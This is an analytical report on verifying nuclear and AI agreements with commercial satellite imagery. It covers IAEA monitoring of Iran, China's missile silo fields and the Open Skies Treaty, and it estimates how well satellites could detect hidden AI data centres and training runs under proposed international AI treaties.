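The IAEA began buying commercial satellite images in the early 2000s, after companies started selling ones sharp enough to be useful. The table gives figures from the IAEA's yearly summaries.

| Year | Commercial images acquired | Verifications in the field | Days in the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1,951 | 2,953 | 13,140 |
| 2021 | 1,786 | 3,042 | 14,649 |
| 2022 | 1,795 | 2,975 | 14,066 |
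| 2023 | 1,768 | 3,136 | 14,302 |

Satellite images have not replaced inspections in the field. Between 2019 and 2023, the number of images the IAEA acquired fell by 9 per cent, while the number of field verifications rose by 6 per cent. Even in 2021, when the pandemic forced inspectors to spend an additional 2,136 days in quarantine, the IAEA kept up its fieldwork and bought fewer images than in 2019. In 2025 its inspectors again spent more than 14,000 days in the field, at over 1,400 facilities, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*.

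Money is unlikely to be the reason. At SkyWatch's starting rate of $725 for a new picture of 25 km², the 1,795 images from 2022 would have cost about $1.3 million, or roughly 1 per cent of the IAEA's €152 million regular budget for safeguards that year. The count may also understate how much imagery the agency's analysts look at. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes how they now stream pictures online and choose the most relevant ones from the seller's catalogue. They also use radar satellites and satellite fleets that often revisit the same place.

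When the agency chooses images from a catalogue, no government selects them for it, which removes one of the objections raised in 1993. A government can still reduce the number of images in the catalogue, as the US government did in 2026.

Analysts at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check a state's account of what it has built and what goes on there against satellite images, inspection results and trade data. The agency also uses satellite images to plan inspections, and *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) cites this practice as a precedent for monitoring data centres. Images are one of the agency's few sources of information on sites that inspectors cannot enter. The IAEA has not been able to apply any safeguards in North Korea since April 2009, and it reports on the facilities there using satellite images and public information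 (Hiroshima for Peace, *Hiroshima Report 2024*, 2024).

### Iran without inspectors

Iran became largely closed to inspection in June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear facilities and the agency withdrew its inspectors. During the attacks, the director general, Rafael Grossi, used commercial satellite images to brief the agency's board on the damage, according to the IAEA (2025). Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reported that by 13 November 2026 inspectors still had no access to the key sites except the power plant at Bushehr.

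The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a June report to its board, describes satellite images of vehicles regularly driving around the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. On 6 February 2026 the agency told Iran about this activity and asked to inspect the tunnels. Iran replied the same day that the complex had come under illegal attack, and repeated its earlier refusal. As at Yongbyon, the images gave the agency good grounds to request a visit, but no visit followed. Newsday reported that the agency also saw activity at the enrichment sites of Natanz and Fordow, but could not confirm its nature or purpose without going there.

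After the new war began on 28 February, the agency also used satellite images to check Iran's complaints. On 3 March it saw damage to the entrance buildings of an enrichment plant at Natanz. When Iran reported attacks on the Bushehr site, the images confirmed damage to a structure about 350 metres from the reactor. A verifier that buys its own images can therefore confirm claims against the states that sponsor most of the satellites as well as against the state it is inspecting.

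The 2026 restrictions seem to have had little effect on this work, at least at first. Iran reported an attack on a heavy water plant at Khondab on 27 March, and the agency observed severe damage there two days later. AFP's *US satellite firm extends Middle East image delay* (2026) had reported that Planet and Vantor were both limiting pictures of the region by then. The agency must have had another supplier, an exemption, or a picture coarse enough to be freely available. In its June report, the agency doesn't name its source, complain of missing pictures, or reproduce the ones it used. The restrictions therefore had more effect on readers who doubt the finding at Khondab, because they have to obtain a picture independently.

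On 27 October Grossi told the Security Council that remote monitoring had found no sign of Iran repairing or rebuilding the bombed facilities, but that "nothing replaces access", according to Arab News' *No sign Iran is rebuilding nuclear sites*. The missing uranium illustrates the need for access. Before the attacks of June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg enriched to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade. A few vehicles could carry that much in containers, so a satellite might photograph the move without anybody recognising it. The agency also doesn't know exactly where one of Iran's four declared enrichment plants is, although satellites have presumably photographed the building many times. Iran declared the plant, at Isfahan, just before the bombing started, and the first inspection never took place.

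Independent analysts have the same difficulty, including those at the Institute for Science and International Security, a private research group in Washington. The institute's *Satellite Imagery Shows Possible High Explosives Containment Vessel at Taleghan 2* describes a 36-metre metal cylinder at an Iranian site, visible in pictures from autumn 2025. Its shape is consistent with the chambers in which Iran had earlier tested explosives for a nuclear weapon, but the institute acknowledges that the pictures alone can't fully settle what it is. Its *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* makes the same point about the enriched uranium, which could have been moved within a site.

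### The silo fields in China

In June 2021 Decker Eveleth and Jeffrey Lewis, researchers working with the Middlebury Institute in California, used Planet's commercial satellite images to find about 120 missile silos under construction in the desert near Yumen in western China. Silos are small, but these lay about 3 km apart in a regular grid, and many sat under the same kind of dome that China had used at a known missile training area. Within weeks Matt Korda and Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists found a second field near Hami, and an analyst at an American air force institute found a third in Inner Mongolia. Together the three fields have more than 300 silos.

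The domes hid the work inside from satellites but made the pattern easier to recognise. China broke no promise by using them, because it had never joined the treaties that forbade the United States and the Soviet Union to conceal such work.

Some Chinese commentators suggested that the supposed silos were a wind farm. Anyone could check this by buying satellite images of the same sites, and later images showed excavations and support buildings that looked nothing like turbines. The American military command responsible for nuclear weapons said the public was discovering what the command had been saying all along. The commercial images allowed it to discuss the sites without releasing any from its own satellites.

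The commercial pictures did not show whether the silos would ever hold missiles. In the 1970s the United States had planned to shuffle 200 missiles among 4,600 shelters, so that an enemy would have to aim at all of them, and China might have had a similar idea. The pictures were equally consistent with 30 warheads being added to China's arsenal, if one in ten of the 300 silos held a missile with one warhead, and with 900, if every silo held a missile with three.

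In December 2025 the Pentagon reported that China had probably loaded more than 100 missiles into the three silo fields, but it published no evidence that would let outsiders check this. The public can therefore verify that the silos exist but has to rely on the American government for what is in them. Similarly, the public can see a data centre's halls in satellite images but needs other sources for information about the chips.

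Commercial satellite images can also show smaller changes. Open Nuclear Network's *Strengthening Nuclear Test Ban Monitoring and Verification* tracks construction and other developments at nuclear test sites, including North Korea's, from July 2023 to March 2024. The British government paid for the project, but readers don't have to trust the government's motives because they can look up images of the same tunnels.

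### What makes a picture usable between rivals

A rival has every reason to doubt a picture that proves it wrong. The table compares what a doubter could do in each case.

| Case | Who could see the pictures? | Could a doubter get others of the place? | Could inspectors check on the ground? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yongbyon, 1993 | the board, in closed session | mostly much coarser ones | no |
| Iraq, 2003 | everyone, as slides | hardly any from the days in question | yes |
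| Silo fields, 2021 | everyone | yes | no |
| Khondab, 2026 | the agency | yes, though many American ones were delayed | no |

Sharing images lets other governments judge the evidence for themselves, but the slides on Iraq were shared with the whole world and still misled many people. Viewers had no way to re-examine them. Anyone who doubts an accusation needs access to the original file and to other pictures of the same place, including those the accuser didn't choose. A commercial archive can provide this access, which is its greatest advantage over a secret one, even if its pictures are less sharp.

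The doubter also has to know that the picture is authentic, meaning it comes from the stated satellite, place and date and nobody has altered it. The simplest forgery is a real picture with a false date. After a missile shot down a Malaysian airliner over Ukraine in July 2014, Russia's defence ministry released satellite pictures that supposedly showed Ukrainian missile launchers moving around at the time. Bellingcat compared them with commercial pictures of the same places and found that the vegetation and ground markings didn't match the dates Russia gave.

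Shadows allow a similar check. The length of a shadow on flat ground is

shadow length = height of the object ÷ tan(elevation of the sun)

An analyst can use shadows to test whether a picture could have been taken at the place, date and time in its caption, because these determine the sun's position. A building 20 m high casts a 20 m shadow when the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, and a shadow of about 35 m at 30 degrees. This test can detect a winter picture passed off as a summer one, but not a picture taken a day earlier than claimed.

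Artificial intelligence has also made it easier to invent the contents of satellite images. In 2021 a team led by Bo Zhao, a geographer at the University of Washington, used AI to generate realistic satellite views of a neighbourhood in Tacoma with the buildings or greenery of other cities. In March 2026, during the war in the Gulf, the Tehran Times, an Iranian newspaper, posted before-and-after images that supposedly showed a destroyed American radar in Qatar. The second image was an AI-altered version of an old Google Earth view of a base in Bahrain, with the parked cars in exactly the same positions.

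A more careful forger would have moved the cars. Digital signatures offer stronger protection. The satellite company computes a short code from the file and signs it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then detect a change to even a single pixel. But a signature proves only that the file is the one the company issued, so it doesn't help if a rival suspects the company or the government that licenses it.

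A second picture from an owner with different loyalties is harder to dismiss. The Washington Post needed such pictures to check Iran's images of damaged American bases, and American limits on new pictures made such checks harder. A government that stops the sale of genuine pictures to protect its forces also removes evidence that others could use to expose a forged one. Rivals can avoid part of this problem by owning the pictures jointly from the start.

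## The Open Skies Treaty and shared pictures

Until 2020, the *Treaty on Open Skies* gave 34 countries in Europe, North America and northern Asia the right to photograph one another's entire territory from the air and to obtain copies of the pictures from any flight. Members of NATO and the former Warsaw Pact signed it on 24 March 1992, and it took effect in 2002. The United States and Russia had reconnaissance satellites and expected to learn little from the flights. Most of the other members had no such satellites, and according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty*, the flights let them collect this kind of information themselves.

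### Flights, cameras and copies

A member announces a flight at least 72 hours before its aircraft arrives in the host country, presents the route on arrival and can take off 24 hours later. This gives the host enough time to move a missile launcher into a shed but not to hide a building. The aircraft is unarmed and carries people from both countries. The host can close an area for flight safety but not for national security. The Soviet Union had wanted security closures, but gave them up in return for the right to supply the aircraft itself, because its military feared hidden sensors on foreign ones.

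The negotiators also had to agree on how much the sensors could show.

| Sensor | NATO's proposal | Soviet proposal | Treaty limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optical cameras | 7.5 cm | 30 cm | 30 cm |
| Radar | 3 m | 10 m | 3 m |
| Infrared scanner | allowed | not allowed | 50 cm |

American officials said the images were detailed enough to tell a tank from a truck, but usually not one model of tank from another. Members could therefore notice an unusual build-up of forces without learning technical secrets. All sensors had to be commercially available to every member, so that no country could gain an advantage from better technology.

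The treaty defines its 30 cm resolution as the smallest distance at which two objects still look separate, which normally takes about two pixels, while satellite companies advertise the width of a single pixel. According to *Open Skies*, a book from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), the members adopted a looser measure after the signing, under which the cameras separate objects about 60 cm apart. A commercial picture with 30 cm pixels shows about as much detail. An analyst could therefore count the cooling fans of a data centre in an Open Skies picture. The 50 cm infrared limit is more generous by today's standards, since it is seven times finer than the resolution of SatVu's thermal satellite images.

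The treaty also addresses rivals' doubts about each other's pictures. Crews seal the film in the presence of both sides, and the observing and the observed country each get a copy. BITS (2019), a German research group on security policy, says the pictures have "a high degree of undisputed authenticity". Any other member can buy a copy of the whole film, including parts that don't support an accusation. The Soviet Union insisted on this equal access. However, only governments may have the pictures, not journalists or research groups.

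Crews may not transmit pictures during the flight, because the negotiators wanted to prevent members from using them to aim an attack almost immediately. The observing country waits at least a day for usable pictures. Developing the film could take up to three days in the host country or ten in its own. Planet's first two holds in March 2026 were similar in length, but the treaty's members had agreed to their delays in advance, and the delays applied to all of them.

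### Two large members leave

The United States withdrew from the treaty in November 2020, complaining that Russia limited the length of flights over Kaliningrad, its territory between Poland and Lithuania, and kept aircraft away from part of its border with Georgia. The treaty bars flights within 10 km of a non-member's border, and Russia applied this rule to two breakaway regions of Georgia that it recognises as states. Critics had also objected when Russia asked in 2016 to use digital cameras, saying they would give it an advantage, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group. Russia's withdrawal took effect on 18 December 2021, according to SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute.

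The treaty has 32 remaining members, according to the *Open Skies Consultative Commission* page of the OSCE, the European security organisation that hosts the treaty's meetings. They can no longer fly over Russia or the United States, and China never joined. The treaty therefore gives no access to the countries whose AI data centres would matter most in an agreement.

Access was never as equal as the treaty's text suggests. The OSCE notes that most members have no suitable aircraft and borrow or share one. Belarus had formed a group with Russia. After Russia left the treaty, Belarus asked Germany and Romania about hiring an aircraft and was told that talks were impossible in the current circumstances, according to the government website Belarus.by. It still has a formal right to order copies of the pictures that other members take, so a right to copies is more useful to a weak or unpopular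 member than a right to fly.

Commercial satellites have since given small states much of what the treaty offered, without its notice requirements or flight quotas. But treaty members have a legal claim to pictures taken under the treaty, while a company can refuse an order or withhold pictures at a government's request.

### A satellite agency for the United Nations

On 25 May 1978, France had proposed a more ambitious way of sharing pictures. It wanted the United Nations to set up an International Satellite Monitoring Agency, which would check compliance with disarmament agreements and could also investigate crises for the Security Council. Later that year the General Assembly voted 121 to 0 to study the idea, with 18 abstentions, including the United States and the Soviet Union.

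*Peacekeeping Satellites* (Dorn, 1987) reports that the experts' 1981 study found nothing in international law to stop an international organisation from monitoring by satellite. The experts considered the agency technically feasible in three stages. It would first interpret pictures from national satellites, then receive them at its own ground stations, and finally launch its own satellites. They put the cost at well under 1 per cent of the world's yearly military spending.

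The United States called the agency "neither feasible nor desirable". It argued that the members would never agree on how to make decisions or who should see the data, that interpreting pictures required information from many other sources, and that the cost would be prohibitive. Cuba feared interference in states' internal affairs. In 1982 the Assembly voted 126 to 9 in support of further work. The Soviet Union and its allies now voted against it. They objected to monitoring that wasn't tied to any disarmament agreement, and considered the agency's legal nature unsettled.

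Both superpowers had an obvious interest in keeping their near-monopoly, but the Americans had a good point about interpretation. Colin Powell's slides on Iraq later misled people because they lacked the context that inspectors had. The first stage also had a practical flaw, since the agency would have depended on pictures from the governments that opposed it. By 1988 the Soviet Union was itself proposing an international verification agency, but the UN never created the one France had proposed. The International Atomic Energy Agency's work with commercial pictures comes closest to the first stage, but it covers only nuclear matters.

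### How much monitoring a deal can bear

Governments rarely agree to limit weapons, although a deal would save both sides money they would otherwise spend on an arms race. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) considers this incomplete, because a state could dispel the fear by letting inspectors go anywhere. The paper argues that states refuse because inspectors looking for banned weapons also learn things that would help in an attack.

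Their model has one state that might secretly arm and another that monitors it. A deal has to meet two requirements. Under the transparency requirement, the chance of detecting a violation must be high enough to make cheating unattractive. Under the security requirement, the monitoring state must not learn so much that it would rather exploit the information than keep the deal. A deal is possible only if some level of monitoring meets both:

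lowest level that deters cheating ≤ level of monitoring ≤ highest level that is safe

If monitoring revealed nothing of military use, states could accept any amount of it, and a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. If one state can already watch the other well enough from outside, they don't need inspections.

The following example is illustrative. Its numbers are invented, and it reduces the model to a single decision. States A and B agree to limit their AI data centres. B would gain 60 from a secret one if A didn't find it and lose 40 if A did. If *p* is the chance of detection, cheating doesn't pay when

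(1 − *p*) × 60 − *p* × 40 ≤ 0, so *p* ≥ 60%

A must also prefer the deal to attacking B's data centres. Suppose that the deal is worth 20 more to A than an attack, as long as A has only what it can see from outside. Every percentage point that inspections add to the chance of detection also makes an attack more valuable, by an amount *r*. The highest safe chance of detection, in per cent, is then

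detection from outside + 20 ÷ *r*

| Detection from outside | *r* | Needed | Highest safe level | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.5 | 60% | 70% | deal with inspections |
| 30% | 1 | 60% | 50% | no deal |
| 45% | 1 | 60% | 65% | deal with inspections |
| 65% | 1 | 60% | 85% | deal without inspections |

In the third row, better pictures from outside make a deal possible, although they wouldn't be enough to support it alone. The inspectors have less to find out, so B can keep them away from more of its secrets.

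Coe and Vaynman test the argument on three periods. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspections, because battleships took years to build and spies could easily see them in the yards. They reached no deal on armies and aircraft, because factories for civilian planes could soon turn out military ones and Britain feared that inspectors would discover how low its stocks of war material were. In the Cold War, talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but similar talks succeeded in 1972 after satellites had improved. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein obstructed inspectors in Iraq in the 1990s to protect himself from a coup, and that the United States wrongly concluded he was hiding weapons.

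The 1972 agreement is the best evidence that pictures alone can make a deal possible, though relations between the superpowers had also changed since 1964. The three periods account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but the trade-off may not have caused that much of it. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* makes the more basic objection that verification matters only once both sides are open to a deal in principle.

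States can soften the trade-off by limiting what inspections reveal. American negotiators first proposed inspections anywhere and at any time for the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, then realised that they couldn't accept such inspections at home. They settled for less access, including a sensor at one Soviet factory that showed only whether a missile leaving it was of the banned type. A neutral monitor that reported only whether a state had complied could in principle avoid the trade-off. The international satellite agency that France proposed might have been one. But both sides would have to trust the monitor, and American spying through the UN's inspections in Iraq gave governments a reason not to.

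### A data centre from outside and from inside

Like a battleship, a large data centre takes a long time to build, mostly in the open, and is hard to disguise. A limit on the number or size of such buildings could therefore be checked largely with pictures. But like an aircraft factory, a data centre can switch between civilian and military work, serving a bank one month and training a military AI system the next. Pictures would be almost no help in detecting violations of a limit on what the chips do, so a deal of that kind would depend on inspections or some other source of information.

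Inspectors inside the building could count the chips and identify their type. They would also see the building's layout and security arrangements, and perhaps learn whose work runs there. A spy among them might steal designs or prepare sabotage. Such an inspection is the high-*r* case in the example.

Pictures taken from outside show a data centre's location, size and construction progress. Sharing them adds hardly any danger between states with good satellites, since each can photograph the other's sites with or without a deal. Even a state without satellites can look up most sites' addresses in Epoch AI's database. Public pictures are therefore an unusually low-risk way to monitor large, known data centres, because they raise the chance of detection without giving a rival much new information.

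This reasoning fails when the location is itself the secret. When President Eisenhower first proposed Open Skies in 1955, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev replied that the Americans wanted to find targets. His suspicion was reasonable. UNIDIR's book cites an analysis by Allan Krass, according to which the United States had the weapons to destroy Soviet nuclear forces but lacked accurate data on where to aim them. According to the book, it is doubtful that any American politician planned such an attack, but a cautious Soviet general could hardly have relied on that.

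Suppose, as in the third row, that better pictures raise detection from outside to 45 per cent but also show A for the first time where B's sites are. If that cuts the deal's advantage over an attack from 20 to 5, the highest safe level falls from 65 to 50 per cent, and the deal is lost.

Few large AI data centres are in the Soviet position of 1955, because their locations are rarely secret. A small military computing site or one under a mountain might be. A state may have legitimate reasons to keep such a site secret, and would resist any search good enough to find it. Pictures seldom reveal these sites, so they pose little threat to them and are of little use for checking them.

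Attackers without their own satellites are a separate problem. A picture that adds nothing to what a rival state already knows may still help an armed group judge the damage from an attack. Open Skies offers two partial remedies, because it gives pictures only to governments and only after a delay.

An Open Skies flight would be more intrusive than a satellite picture, because the host would have to let a rival's aircraft overhead, but less intrusive than an inspection, because nobody would enter the building. An infrared scanner with a resolution of 50 cm could probably show which cooling units were giving off heat, and so whether a finished hall was running. Nobody has yet demonstrated this with satellites at an AI data centre. The host would also know exactly which pictures the rival had.

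## What proposed AI agreements ask of satellites

No treaty yet limits AI computing the way nuclear treaties limited missiles, but researchers have drawn up detailed plans for verifying compliance with one. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight such plans and found that six use satellites. The plans differ in how much they would rely on satellites, and three studies from 2024 and 2025 show the range.

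### From first choice to supplement

In August 2024 Wasil and colleagues listed ten methods for detecting forbidden data centres and forbidden training runs, the long computations that produce an AI model. Remote sensing came first among the methods that a state can use without the other side's permission. They expected sharp images to show cooling units and deliveries of equipment, and thought infrared "particularly promising" for hidden sites because heat is hard to mask. But their table of evasion techniques includes underground halls and cooling systems that pump heat into a large body of water, which would make sites harder to detect. Infrared detection also remains largely untested on AI data centres.

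Scher and Thiergart expected less of satellites in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They thought a search for secret data centres "unlikely to be the load-bearing part of a verification regime". They rated the feasibility of using ordinary satellite pictures as high, with less than a year of preparation, but that rating describes how easily a government could use the method, not how often it would detect cheating. They preferred to track the chips. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones, so inspectors could register each new chip at the factory and follow it to a data centre, where they would count the chips and install cameras. They thought a chip registry and physical inspections were also feasible within a year, while chips that report their own location would take two to four years.

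In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle check an agreement without the others. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. The researchers include satellite pictures only among 15 supplementary methods, which they consider too narrow or too easy to evade.

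| Study | Job for satellites | Judgement | What carries most of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasil and colleagues | find forbidden data centres by sight and by heat | a useful starting point | inspections, combined with many other methods |
| Scher and Thiergart | notice new data centres, chip factories and power plants | ready within a year, but unreliable against secret sites | chip records, inspections and cameras |
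| Baker and colleagues | help to find hidden data centres | a supplement | devices in and around the chips, and informants |

Expectations of satellites have fallen mainly because of distributed training, in which several separate data centres work on one model. A more cunning opponent doesn't explain the fall, because all three studies assume a state that is trying to hide what it does. Scher and Thiergart's example of distributed training is a run that needs 100,000 H100 chips, which a state could divide among 20 sites with 5,000 chips each. Even if this made the run 30 per cent more expensive, a government could afford it. Each site would need about 6 MW, which is below the 10 MW at which the cooling plant starts to look too large for its building.

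The alternatives to satellites also have weaknesses. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the three technical layers until researchers solve a long list of problems. Whistleblowers and interviews need no new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work where the staff is small and closely watched. The electricity data that Wasil and colleagues recommend may come from the suspected state's own grid company or from spies.

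Despite their low rank, satellites can also help expose a site that nobody recognises in the images. A state that fears being photographed has to build underground, under water or in disguise, and Baker and colleagues point out that this requires more money, unusual contractors and more people who know the secret. Any of those people could reveal it.

### How small a site a treaty would have to find

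The most detailed draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of AI much smarter than humans. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban any training run that takes more than 10²⁴ operations. It would also require every group of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s to be in a monitored facility. In 2025, 16 H100s cost about $500,000.

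The time that a hidden site would need to break the ban follows from the H100's peak speed with 8-bit numbers. If the chips run at half that speed without interruption,

time in seconds = 10²⁴ ÷ (number of chips × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5)

The table combines this with what Koopmanschap and Barten expect a satellite to show at each size. The last row is an extrapolation.

| H100 chips | Power | What a satellite shows | Time to reach the limit |
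|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | a cooling plant too large for the building | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | 12 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | at most a 12-metre container | 4 months |
| 16 | 0.02 MW | nothing | 2 years |

The smallest site that satellites can reliably pick out is thus about 600 times larger than the smallest one the treaty would monitor. Someone with a container full of chips could exceed the training limit in four months. The gap is likely to widen, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the number of operations needed falls by a factor of three each year. MIRI's more recent *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) focuses on the problem of many small sites.

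Restrictions on AI research would be even harder to check by satellite. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis of the technical innovations behind two large models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of these innovations with less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide. Scher considers groups of chips that small "effectively undetectable". The paper lists 28 ways to check research restrictions, with no separate entry for satellites. For secret projects, it starts with whistleblowers and suggests large rewards and asylum for their families.

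Satellites would be much better suited to verifying a less ambitious treaty. If governments agreed only to limit or declare data centres above 100 MW, each hall would be large enough to recognise, and most would take a year and a half or more to build. However, nobody would check the smaller sites, which could together do work that the treaty forbids at a single large site.

### Declared and undeclared sites

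An inspector checking a declared site has its address and the state's account of how many halls it has and when more will open. Satellite images can contradict that account, as they did Musk's one-gigawatt claim for his second Memphis site. An inspector looking for undeclared sites has no address or account to start from, and must check every building that could be a data centre.

The second task is harder even with an equally good test. Suppose a country has 20,000 large industrial buildings, 10 of which hide a data centre. An analyst has a test, based on satellite pictures, that catches 90 per cent of hidden data centres and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other buildings.

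true finds = 10 × 0.90 = 9

false alarms = 19,990 × 0.01 ≈ 200

The analyst now has 209 suspicious buildings, of which only about one in 23 is a data centre, and has missed one data centre. Suppose the analyst then applies a test with the same error rates to 100 declared sites, 10 of which have more halls than the state admitted. The test again finds 9 of the 10, but it wrongly flags only about one of the 90 accurately declared sites, so nine in ten flags are correct. The share of correct flags is higher only because accurately declared sites outnumber under-declared ones by 9 to 1, whereas other buildings outnumbered data centres by 1,999 to 1 in the search.

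A false-alarm rate of 1 per cent may be too optimistic. Koopmanschap and Barten cite American survey data in which 43 per cent of commercial buildings above 18,500 m² have a cooling tower, so a cooling tower on a building that size is weak evidence of a data centre. Among smaller buildings the share is 3 per cent. If industrial buildings had cooling towers at the same rates, checking the 20,000 buildings for cooling towers alone would raise about 8,600 false alarms if all were above that size, or about 600 if all were below it. A usable test has to compare the cooling plant with the size of the building. The image classifier recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample, which is encouraging, but that result does not show how many other buildings it would flag.

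Narrowing 20,000 buildings to 209 suspects is still a great improvement, because an analyst can check each of the 209 again. At SkyWatch's starting rate, a new sharp picture of 1 km² costs $29, so pictures of all 209 would cost about $6,000. Suppose this second check again catches 90 per cent of the data centres and wrongly keeps 5 per cent of the other buildings. About 8 data centres and 10 other buildings would remain.

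MIRI's draft treaty would allow at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country. These are short-notice visits to sites that another party finds suspicious. Inspectors could visit all 18 remaining suspected sites within a year, but they would need more than ten years to visit the original 209. Satellites can therefore help a search by shortening the list to what inspectors can handle, even if they can't prove that a building is a data centre.

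The calculation assumes that the two tests misidentify different buildings. But a refrigerated warehouse has a large cooling plant that is visible in both coarse and sharp images, so both tests may well misidentify it as a data centre. Electricity records would make a better second test because they don't depend on appearance. They could still produce false matches, because smelters, paper mills and the 137 cryptocurrency mines that the US Energy Information Administration has identified draw power steadily day and night, as data centres do.

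Finding a data centre doesn't prove a breach of an agreement. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 MW at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide, and many of them have no AI chips. An inspector still has to go inside or get information from someone who has.

Chip records can help inspectors check whether any hidden chips remain. When Koopmanschap and Barten wrote, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that further work would leave about a million unaccounted for, which sets a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden site. The limit is loose, since a million chips would fill 100 sites of 10,000 each. If a treaty tracked every new chip from the factory, inspectors would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the treaty began. That search would become easier over time as the untracked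 chips aged and failed.

### Reused, underground and underwater sites

A state could set up a secret data centre in an existing building by putting AI chips in an ordinary data centre that already has the power and cooling, or in a closed factory. Teague and colleagues think that disguising a data centre as an ordinary industrial building is the easiest way to hide one. The equipment can arrive in normal lorries, staff can come and go without surprising anyone, and there is little construction for a satellite to photograph. Old images help less here than they did at Yongbyon in North Korea, because they would show only the building's earlier use as a factory.

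Underground sites require more work. Teague and colleagues suggest that a state could use a mine, generate its own power and pass off the digging as mining. Engineers could repair the machines as easily as on the surface. The excavated rock, the power supply and the outlets for hot air or water might be visible from above, but a working mine has all of these too. None of the studies tests how often an analyst could tell a hidden data centre from an ordinary mine, so their pessimism about underground sites rests on judgement.

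Underwater data centres are the only hidden type for which somebody has worked out the chances of detection in detail. Teague and colleagues considered a site with 100,000 H100s, which would need 150 to 200 MW and perhaps 75 to 100 sealed containers on the seabed. They asked whether its heat would show at the surface. In rough terms,

temperature rise = heat output ÷ (4 × 10⁶ × current speed × width of the site × depth of mixing)

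where 4 × 10⁶ is the energy in joules that warms a cubic metre of seawater by one degree. With 200 MW, a site 100 m wide and water that mixes to a depth of 10 m, a current of 0.17 m/s keeps the rise to 0.3°C. At 0.5 m/s it is 0.1°C. The sea surface naturally varies by 0.3 to 0.5°C even in its steadier regions, so a thermal satellite would probably notice nothing. A lake would be a poor hiding place, because in nearly still water the rise could reach 0.7°C, or 2.4°C in summer.

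The highest-resolution thermal satellites would not solve this. SatVu's HotSat-2 records an infrared band suited to measuring hot equipment on land, but measuring sea temperature precisely requires two other bands, which only much lower-resolution instruments record. Radar and optical satellites can't detect machines 35 m underwater either.

Satellites can see ships, though. Only about 60 vessels in the world lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the heavy power cables that such a site would need. Most carry transponders that broadcast their position, and a radar satellite can spot a ship that has switched its transponder off. The site would also need frequent repairs. When Meta trained a version of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, failures and other unplanned events interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. At the same rate, 100,000 chips would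 suffer an interruption every half hour. Not all of these would need a technician, but a state would have to either install many spare machines or keep sending ships, which a satellite could photograph.

Teague and colleagues conclude that a state would more likely hide its chips underground or in an ordinary-looking building. This seems right, and it makes satellites less useful, because they work best against the method a cheating state is least likely to choose.

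Scher and Thiergart advise governments not to put AI data centres on sensitive military sites, because a government is unlikely to let foreign inspectors in. The United States, however, plans to lease military land for data centres. Satellites could count the halls there, but the chips inside would be much harder to verify than those at a commercial campus.

### Who would get the pictures

A member that finds a breach also has to convince the others. For this, MIRI's draft treaty copies arms-control rules on national technical means, including promises not to interfere with such monitoring or conceal activities from it. The treaty's technical body would have no satellites of its own and would depend on what members' intelligence services chose to share. The body would have to pass everything it received to the United States and China, but the article on information sharing gives no other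 member the right to receive all of it.

The promise not to interfere with satellites probably wouldn't keep commercial images on the market. It protects a state's own satellites, and Washington's 2026 request to American companies didn't stop any foreign satellite from working. The table compares three ways of controlling the images. Its entries are inferences and apply to sites large enough to recognise in satellite images.

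| Arrangement | Who could detect a breach? | Who could prove it to others? | What could a member without satellites do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone can buy pictures | any member, and outsiders too | whoever finds it, because a doubter can order another picture | buy pictures and hire an analyst |
| One government can cut off sales | everybody before the cut, mainly states with satellites after it | anybody with pictures from before the cut; afterwards mainly the government that made it | use free 10 m pictures, or ask for a release |
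| Only states with satellites have pictures | those states | those states, if they are willing to show secret pictures and others believe them | trust an ally, or trust nobody |

Today's market falls between the first two rows, because the American government can cut off only American sellers. The second arrangement is particularly risky for a treaty because the government that can stop sales may be the one under suspicion, or may be protecting an ally. It could also release only the pictures that support its case. A short delay would do verifiers little harm.

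Baker and colleagues are less worried about weaker states. They suggest that a third country could rely on the United States to catch China cheating, and on China to catch the United States, because each has a strong interest in doing so. This is a good reason to expect somebody to look but a weaker reason to believe what they report, since each rival also has a motive to exaggerate. The arrangement also fails if both governments are cheating and would rather not discuss it.

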